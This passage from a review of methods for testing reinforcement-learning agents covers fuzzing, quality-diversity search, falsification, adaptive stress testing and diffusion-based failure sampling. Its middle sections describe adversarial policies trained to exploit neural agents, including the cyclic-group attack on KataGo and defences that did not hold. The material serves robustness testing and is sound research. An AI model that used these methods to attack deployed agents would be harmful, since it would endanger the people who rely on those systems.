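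Whichever unit the tester chooses, visiting a region once is a weak test of the agent's decisions there. If the agent chooses badly in 2% of a region's states, a single visit marks the region as covered but has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Even 50 independent visits would miss it 36% of the time. Nguyen and Grunske (2022), in *BeDivFuzz*, make the same objection to branch coverage in ordinary programs, where most covered branches may have run only once. They argue that a tester should also look at how evenly the tests are spread over the branches.

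Testing agents is also hard because their bad decisions often have no visible effect. Pang and colleagues ran a self-driving car 1,000 times for 10 seconds (100 frames) each and forced the steering fully left or right in some of the frames. Doing this in one frame never caused a collision, and doing it in half of the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of the runs. An agent can therefore make a terrible choice and still pass the test because it recovers in the next few frames, even though the same choice might be fatal with a lorry in the next lane.

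To check an agent's decisions, a tester has to try alternatives to its actions or calculate their results, as Pouget et al. and Pranger et al. do. Coverage can show where the tester hasn't looked, but it can't replace that check.

### Prediction error as curiosity

If densities are a poor measure of novelty, a better measure might still make a better guide. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaced the mixture models with two small neural networks. Their tool, CureFuzz, gives the first network random weights and never changes them, so that it turns each state into arbitrary but fixed numbers. It trains the second network to reproduce these numbers for the states that the agent visits. The error on a state s is

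```
E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²        T = fixed network, P = trained network
```

Suppose the fixed network outputs 0.8 for a state. If the trained network hasn't been trained on similar states, it might output 0.1, a squared error of 0.49. After training on many similar states, it might output 0.7, and the error falls to 0.01. He and colleagues average this error over an episode to measure how new the episode is, and they call this measure curiosity. The trained network predicts the fixed network's output, not the agent's next action. The fixed network's outputs have no meaning, but they are useful here because the trained network can't predict them accurately without training on similar states.

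This avoids multiplying 100 densities together, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the complexity of the environment. CureFuzz also prioritizes seeds that seem likely to cause a crash, because a search for novelty alone could spend its time on harmless variations, such as different arrangements of parked cars.

He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on four kinds of task and report that it found more crashes, and more distinct types of crash, than the earlier method they compared it with. They also used the crashes to repair the agents, after which CureFuzz found 73% fewer. Pang and colleagues had reported a similar result for aircraft avoidance, where retraining cut the number of crashes from 139 to 29 without lowering the average return. Each study tested the repaired agents with the same fuzzer that had found the crashes used to repair them. The repaired agents are clearly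 better at handling the crashes that fuzzer tends to find, but they may still have faults it tends to miss.

### Stopping runs that look familiar

A fuzzer can also find more failures in the same time by stopping some episodes early. SeqDivFuzz, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2023, pauses each episode at set checkpoints. It uses a model trained before the search to check whether the sequence of states so far is different enough from earlier ones, and abandons the episode if it isn't. If this stopped 60% of episodes a third of the way through, the average episode would take 60% of its former time, and the tester could run about 1.7 times as many.

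An episode can begin like many others and go wrong only near the end, so stopping it early would save time but miss the failure the tester wants to find. Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on how soon a failing episode starts to look unusual. Kang and colleagues found, however, that SeqDivFuzz was good at discovering varied crashes.

*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes IIFuzzing, which addresses the problem more directly by predicting failure instead of novelty. It learns which patterns of states and actions tend to end safely and stops runs that show them. In four common test settings, it found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than a recent fuzzer in the same time, and the failures were more varied. The gain is useful but limited by how much time early stopping can save, because stopping some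 runs doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

### Generating starts instead of altering them

Small random changes can produce impossible starts, such as two cars in the same place. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, try to avoid this with G-Model, which generates starts with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples similar to the ones it learned from. The aim is to produce valid starts without writing rules for each environment.

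G-Model uses the novelty of each episode's final state to steer its generator towards different kinds of failure. On five benchmarks, including driving and aircraft avoidance, Li and colleagues report more diverse failures than the best earlier methods found. Lin and colleagues found G-Model's searches slow, but the two results don't conflict, because Lin and colleagues measured the number of tests before the first failure. A generator that learns from normal starting states wouldn't be expected to produce a failing one quickly.

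He et al. object that the final state leaves out everything that happened before it. Two cars can hit the same wall for different reasons, one because it braked too late and the other because it swerved to avoid a cyclist.

### A grid of behaviours

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, let the tester define what counts as different. They borrowed quality-diversity search from robotics, where researchers use it to find many ways of doing a task. The tester chooses two measurements of the agent's behaviour and divides each into 50 bands, making a grid of 2,500 cells. For LunarLander, the measurements were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

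MAP-Elites, the main algorithm they tried, works like this:

1. Run the agent from 1,000 random starts and place each one in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
2. If several starts belong in a cell, keep the one with the lowest return.
3. Alter some of the starts in the grid and run the agent from the results.
4. Put each new start in its cell if the cell is empty or the new return is lower.
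5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test budget runs out.

A fuzzer guided only by low returns can use its whole budget testing around one weak point. MAP-Elites compares each starting state only with others that led to similar behaviour, so a state that leads to a very bad landing can't replace one that leads to a poor landing of another kind.

In 5,000 tests of LunarLander, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing, and its failures filled 189% more cells. That agent fails from about 0.5% of random starts, so random testing should find only about 25 failures, and a 206% increase is a few dozen more. MAP-Elites also found 30% more failures with the walking robot and up to 12% more with the taxi, but in those tasks its failures didn't fill significantly more cells, which means it didn't find significantly more kinds of failure.

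The LunarLander failures also looked less diverse by another measure, as their final states were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. These would be much the same failure by G-Model's measure, but many different failures on the grid. Which measure is more useful for repairing the agent might depend on whether the mistake was in the landing or in the slide.

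They also tried novelty search, which ignores the return and only looks for new behaviour. It found 56% more failures than random testing with the walking robot but 23% fewer with the taxi. With other pairs of measurements for the robot, its results ranged from about 90% more failures to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites was steadier, finding 11.5% more than random testing even with the least favourable pair. Using the return seems to keep the search useful when the tester has chosen the measurements badly.

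Choosing those measurements takes some knowledge of the task. A longer article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, reduces this need. Its method runs the agent several times from each start in a random environment and uses those runs to define behaviour in a way that works for any task. The article makes a more modest claim about the number of failures, that the search finds more diverse failures without finding significantly fewer.

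## Opponents trained to make an agent fail

Most of the searches described so far choose a starting state and then don't intervene in the episode. When other agents share the environment, a tester can also control one of them and use it to steer the tested agent towards failure at every step. One way to do this is to train an adversarial policy, an agent rewarded for making another agent, the victim, fail.

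The victim's own policy stays fixed during this training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that this turns a two-player game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary, because the victim's reactions become part of the environment:

```
T_adv(s′ | s, a) = sum over victim actions b of  π_victim(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)
```

Here π_victim(b | s) is the probability that the victim takes action b in state s. The adversary doesn't need to know these probabilities, because it can learn by playing against the victim many times, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the adversary learns to win, the victim has a weakness, but if it doesn't, the victim may still have one that this training run missed.

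The adversary can only do what an ordinary participant could do. Other attackers have powers that participants usually lack. Some alter the victim's observations directly. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by moving, but can't delete a building from it. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents crossing a small grid succeeded in 95.8% of normal episodes but only 2.5% under the worst attack on their observations. Special training raised the second figure to 77.5%. Others remove some of the victim's available actions, and *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that victims of these attacks don't recover with more training.

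### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to defeat simulated robots in simple contests. In one, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, which here means playing against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

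The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so an unusual sight alone doesn't explain the adversarial blocker's success.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the runner's network and the blocker's policy unchanged.

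| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against an ordinary blocker but badly hurts it against the adversarial one. Blinding the runner changes only its input, so its losses must come from how it reacts to seeing the adversary's body, and physical obstruction can't explain them. This is much better evidence of a cause than a ranking based on visits. The blinded runner is in effect another policy, and it wins 99% of the time, so nearly all of these failures were avoidable. But the test doesn't identify the step at which the runner goes wrong, or which feature of the pose causes the error.

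The attack worked less well in other contests. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries beat two other victims only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged adversaries won much less often than humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim's input, which contains 15 numbers for a four-legged opponent's joint positions and 24 for a humanoid's. A four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

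Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The retraining does seem to have fixed the original confusion, because the new adversary had to win differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

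The robots weren't especially good at their contests, so a more skilled agent might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses this to search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

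Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their adversary searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Once Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

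They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and this one found a much deeper problem:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search isn't a practical defence. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% to 72% may be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large to be.

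The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's defeats were therefore avoidable, even by players far weaker than KataGo.

Training the second adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or about six years on a single graphics processor of the type used. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), instead uses quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites, to find game situations that a trained team handles badly. This is faster than training an opponent, but it doesn't produce one that can bring those situations about.

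### A failure region people could describe

In the attack described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside, so that they form a closed loop with enemy stones on both sides. KataGo misses many chances to save the loop. For most of the game it predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often starts predicting a loss only one move before the capture.

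David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a likely explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to estimate a group's safety by counting liberties along it in every direction until it reaches the ends. A loop has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimates the group's safety.

Wu says in another thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that this isn't proven, but there is good evidence for it. When Wu edited positions one connection at a time, the big misjudgement appeared only when a connection closed the loop. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the loop. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against cyclic positions changed the same channels. Testers can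 rarely trace an agent's failure to a particular part of its network, and Wang and colleagues could do so only because they already knew which two positions to compare.

The failure region consists of positions where KataGo has a large group that loops back on itself, a pattern simple enough for people to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same attack against several other leading programs.

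The description was also more useful against other programs than the trained adversary was. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it still predicted KataGo's replies. People could adapt the idea to each program and beat both.

Wu had already noticed around 2020 or 2021 that KataGo and other programs misjudged cyclic groups, but nobody seems to have known that an opponent could reliably force the programs into such positions. A tester therefore needs to find the states that an agent misjudges and also check whether an opponent can make the agent reach them.

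### Did any defence hold?

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to begin from cyclic positions, and the original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu observed that an early patched network had improved mostly in positions shortly before the capture, when the danger is obvious but it may be too late to save the group. Wu expected the network to need several more rounds of training to learn about earlier positions.

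Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

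| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
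| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position. The nine rounds of training gave some protection, since the separately trained adversary hardly ever won once KataGo searched more deeply. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. The final adversary of the series, which had used 26%, still won 42% of games at a very high level of search.

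The defences did work against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. Retesting a repaired agent on its old failures can therefore make it look much safer than it is. This also applies to the agents repaired after fuzzing.

The new cyclic attacks differed mainly in the size of the loop and the arrangement of stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way, but the network's training on some variants didn't carry over to others. The network may therefore have many separate failure regions where a person would see only one.

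The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they haven't tested this directly. A program that practises only against copies of itself never meets an opponent that plays differently, so it may never learn that its method of judging groups is wrong.

Nobody appears to have shown since then that a Go program can withstand a newly trained adversary. *ResTNet* (2024), which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, substantially reduces the success rate of an existing cyclic adversary, previously 70.44%. But the earlier defences also withstood existing adversaries. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*) and from the preceding year list no fix for cyclic groups. This is weak evidence, because a fix would probably come in a new network rather than a new version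 of the program. Training against adversaries may work better elsewhere. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against constantly improving attackers became steadily more robust on tests held out from training.

### Would these positions ever come up?

The adversary's 97% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo fails in normal use, and someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may never notice the problem. Wu estimates that the network's way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and says that cyclic groups are too rare in professional games to provide enough training examples.

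But all of these positions can be reached by legal moves, and how often they come up depends on who is playing. If one game in 100 is against somebody who knows the attack and wins 90% of the time with it, the program loses nine games in every 1,000 that way, however rare cyclic groups are in other games. An intermediate amateur had reported using the attack successfully on another public server about two months before Pelrine's wins became news. A fixed agent is particularly exposed because an attacker can practise on a copy for as long as they like.

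Some agents face opponents in normal use. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) finds that attackers trained by reinforcement learning reduce the reward of agents defending computer networks significantly more than attackers that follow a fixed strategy. Testing such a defender only against fixed strategies would overstate its performance.

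The objection is stronger when an opponent can cause a failure that no policy could prevent. A car that deliberately rams another will cause a crash however well the other driver drives. Gleave and colleagues chose contests with a winner and a loser partly for this reason, and researchers who train simulated road users to cause crashes have to limit how those road users behave.

### Agents that fail to cooperate

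Agents that are supposed to work together can also fail without any opponent. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices by the agents, rather than from one agent's inability to do its own job. Their method, DisQ, looks for starting states where the agents disagree about how well the episode will go. It works for agents that estimate a Q-value for each action:

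```
Qmax_i(s) = the highest Q-value agent i gives to any of its actions in s

D(s)      = sum over all pairs of agents i, j of  |Qmax_i(s) − Qmax_j(s)|
```

If one agent predicts a total reward of 100 and its partner predicts 20, D is 80. Since both trained on the same reward, at least one of them is probably wrong. DisQ runs an episode only if D exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues used 25 trial episodes to set the threshold so that about 10% of random starts would exceed it. Computing D requires one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so rejecting a start takes almost no compute.

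DisQ can filter starts from any source. Gross and colleagues combined it with random testing and with a genetic algorithm that looks for starts with low reward. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% or so under random testing. Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, repeated 25 times. They trained agents for every task in two ways, with a separate network for each agent and with one network that all the agents shared. In four of these combinations, the percentages of executed episodes that failed were:

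| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent directs another to a landmark, own networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover two landmarks, own networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, own networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

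In the first task, the genetic algorithm found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes with DisQ and 2,691 in 25,000 episodes without it. DisQ is therefore most useful when simulation is slow. With a fast simulator, a tester might prefer to run every episode and collect more failures. In the third task, DisQ discarded most of the starts that would have led to failures, and the genetic algorithm did far better without it.

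DisQ made no useful difference in the zombie game because the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward there. DisQ also misses disagreements that arise later in an episode. When two agents with their own networks covered two landmarks, only 22% of failures had a large gap at the start, while another 60% developed one during the episode. Monitoring the gap throughout would catch more failures but would also raise many false alarms, since 38% of successful episodes had a large gap at some point.

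Disagreement between agents isn't always a mistake. Agents that see different parts of a situation can reasonably expect different rewards, and if they share a network, their expectations can differ only because they see different things. It is also impossible to tell from a low total reward whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them acted badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this and checked how often failures involved visible coordination problems. In the task with two landmarks, agents with their own networks collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Poor coordination probably contributes to many of the failures DisQ finds, but more than half of the failed episodes in that task had no collision.

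## Searching for runs that break a safety requirement in driving and flight

Engineers who build cars and aircraft often write down what the vehicle must never do, such as come within 2 metres of another vehicle. Falsification is the search for a run that breaks such a requirement. The tester controls the disturbances, which are the things the vehicle can't control, such as sensor noise, wind and the movements of pedestrians. The search needs only a simulator, so it works on both neural networks and hand-written controllers. Several of the systems below are hand-written.

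### Turning a requirement into a number

An oracle that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives a search nothing to follow until it happens to hit a failure. Falsification therefore uses a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, and near zero if it is a close call. For the requirement "always keep at least 2 metres from other vehicles", it is

```
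robustness = minimum over all steps t of  (distance at t − 2)
```

Suppose a car follows another for five steps, and in a second run the car ahead brakes a little harder:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, distance (m) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | |
| First run, distance − 2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Second run, distance (m) | 9.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 | |
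| Second run, distance − 2 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The first run passes, but its robustness is low, so the search tries similar disturbances. The second run breaks the requirement at step 4.

Requirements can also concern timing. Testers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language in which "always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" becomes a maximum. For example, a requirement might let the gap fall below 3 metres if it returns to at least 3 metres within two steps. For the first run, the program takes the largest gap in each window of three steps (9, 6 and 4 metres), subtracts 3 from each, and keeps the smallest result as the robustness. This is 1, so the run meets the requirement despite its brief dip to 2.6 metres.

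The number can guide the search poorly. If a requirement limits both distance and speed, the program keeps the smaller of two margins in different units, and the search may try to reduce the wrong one. If the requirement concerns which gear a car is in, the number may stay flat and then jump, so small changes to the input don't show where to search next.

### What each search method assumes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) review the older ways of lowering the robustness. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) add a new method and compare it with FReaK, a strong recent one.

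| Method | How it searches | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, Nelder–Mead | Changes the whole input and compares the robustness of finished runs | Only the final number, but it ignores the order of events |
| Rapidly-exploring random trees | Grows a tree of reachable states towards random targets | Access to the simulator's state and a sensible distance between states |
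| Reinforcement learning, tree search | Picks disturbances one step at a time | Many simulated steps, and a way to restart or replay runs |
| FReaK | Fits a linear model to a transformed version of the system and solves for a bad input | A system that the linear model describes well |
| DiffTilt | Generates inputs together with predicted runs, and steers them towards low predicted robustness | Earlier runs to train on, and a robustness value that changes gradually |

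Khandait and colleagues report that DiffTilt matches or beats existing methods on standard benchmarks, including a simulated automatic gearbox and a line of five cars. They also use the search to find parking manoeuvres for a tractor with a trailer. They require that the tractor never reach its parking place, so a run that breaks the requirement is one that parks successfully.

### The most likely failure

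Almost any car will crash if the disturbances are violent enough, for example if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment. A search for the lowest robustness may return just such a run. Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, looks for the most likely failure instead. An adversary chooses a disturbance x at each step, and Lee and colleagues give it this reward:

```
reward =  R_E              if the run ends in a failure
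          −d               if the run ends without a failure
          log p(x | s)     at every earlier step
```

R_E is a nonnegative constant, d is the run's smallest distance from a failure, and p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s. The sum of the log densities is the log of their product, so if the penalty for missing a failure is large enough, the most likely failing run has the highest total reward.

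Suppose a pedestrian must be pushed a total of 4 units to end up in front of a car, and each step's push follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The log-density of a push x is −x²/2 plus a constant. One push of 4 lowers the log-density by 8, while four pushes of 1 lower it by only 2 in total. The four small pushes are therefore about 400 times as likely (e⁶), so the adversary will choose them.

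### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed an instruction to climb or descend five seconds after receiving it.

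The prototype was a closed program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary chose random seeds instead of disturbances. Each seed fixed the simulator's next random draws, so a tree search could return to any promising point by replaying the seeds that led to it, then try different seeds from there.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random testing of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% figure doesn't measure risk, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then searched for a near-collision in each. The search may also have missed near-collisions in the other 82 encounters.

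In several cases the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found a more serious problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and conflicting messages could leave all three with the same instruction, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

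Other near-collisions came from manoeuvres too sudden for any system to respond to. Lee and colleagues say these are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots get an earlier traffic warning that was missing from the simulator. The "most likely" failure is therefore only the most likely under the tester's model of the disturbances.

They also searched for runs in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. Starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten best runs from each, they found 28 such runs. The reverse search found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed. Runs from the same encounter may be nearly identical, so it is better to compare the number of encounters that produced them, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X also had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS in much larger sets of random simulations.

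### A pedestrian at a crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car's hand-written controller treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind, and ignored anybody who hadn't stepped off the kerb. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

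| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search (average run) | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Score, tree search | Score, reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m from the middle of the lane | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, from opposite sides | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

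A score closer to zero means smaller disturbances. Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but they multiplied the tree search step counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs. The table leaves out this factor. Without it, reinforcement learning has a much smaller advantage in two scenarios and needs 43 times as many steps as tree search in the other. This comparison is still uneven because the tree search figures count only the steps before a first collision.

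The scores also don't measure likelihood exactly. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-density with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance from the expected disturbance in standard deviations. The total penalty is 2.77 for the four small pushes in the earlier example and 1.61 for the single large one, so the less likely run gets the better score. The adversary may therefore have settled on a failure that isn't the most likely one.

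The collision with the pedestrian who started further back was the most useful. The pedestrian walked almost normally into the road, and the car reacted too late because it hadn't been sensing beyond the kerb. Koren and colleagues recommend extending the car's sensing range. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and those collisions didn't show how to improve it.

### Why one failing run is not enough

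A developer who fixes only the worst or most likely failing run may leave the rest of its failure region, and every other failure region, unfixed. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, each drawn from a standard bell curve. A failure occurs if x₁ is at least 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3. The failures fill two separate corners, and the most likely points, (3, 3) and (−3, 3), are equally likely. A search for the single most likely failure finds a point in one corner and does not reveal the other corner.

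The most likely failing run may also look unlike any real run. In a run with 96 noise values, the most likely value of each is zero, so the most likely failing run has almost no noise except where noise is needed to cause the crash, while a real sensor is noisy all the time.

Later methods therefore try to sample from the whole distribution of failures. For disturbances x with density p(x), the target is

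```
p(x | failure)  is proportional to  p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise
```

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) samples failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move towards likely failures. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, 78% of its samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% of random runs. The method found collisions caused by sensor noise and others caused by the pedestrian's movements, while the simpler methods found only those caused by noise. But it needs to compute gradients through the simulator, which many simulators don't allow.

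The 2024 method, DiFS, needs no gradients from the simulator. It trains a diffusion model, like the one in G-Model, to produce disturbances for a requested level of robustness:

1. Draw random disturbances, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Train the model on these runs, and set a threshold that separates the least robust runs from the rest.
3. Ask the model for new disturbances with robustness between the threshold and failure, and simulate them.
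4. Lower the threshold, retrain the model on the runs below the old one, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

Delecki and colleagues tested it on software that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. The aircraft began at 600 feet with its nose 30 degrees down, and the disturbances were 1,200 noise values added to its readings of orientation and rotation. About one random run in 9,000 crashed. After the model was trained on 100,000 simulations, 69% of its samples crashed. Of the random crashes in a reference set, 98% had a model sample close to them, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find a single failure, so its low coverage isn't really a defect.

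### A crossroads with 770 million random runs

DiFS always starts from the same situation, but *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any starting positions and speeds at a simulated crossroads. The tested car arrives from the south, and one other vehicle arrives from any of the four roads. The car follows a fixed path and controls only its speed, using noisy readings of the other vehicle's relative position and velocity. A run has 23 such readings of four numbers each, so the model generates 92 noise values. Robustness is the smallest distance between the vehicles.

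Wang and colleagues ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to find out what the real failures look like. They then trained a separate diffusion model for each direction and compared these models with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the worst runs so far and draws new runs from that curve. Coverage is the share of collisions in the random simulations that are similar to at least one generated collision.

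| Other vehicle arrives from | Random runs | Random collisions | Generated runs that collide, diffusion | Generated runs that collide, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | None |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |

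Collisions in the south were the rarest, at about one in 700,000 random runs, yet a fifth of the generated runs collided after 16 hours of training on one graphics card. The cross-entropy method found none, probably because the collisions were too scattered for a bell curve to describe.

In the north, the diffusion model was only about six times as efficient as random testing and took 90 hours to train. At the cluster's average speed, the random runs for this direction would have taken less than two hours, so random testing was adequate. In the west, the model missed more than half of the known collisions.

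Even high coverage doesn't guarantee that the failures occur in the right proportions. The published training procedure doesn't correct for how often the model generates each kind of run, so it may overproduce some kinds of collision. Wang and colleagues could compare their results with real random failures only because they chose a noise level that made collisions reasonably common.

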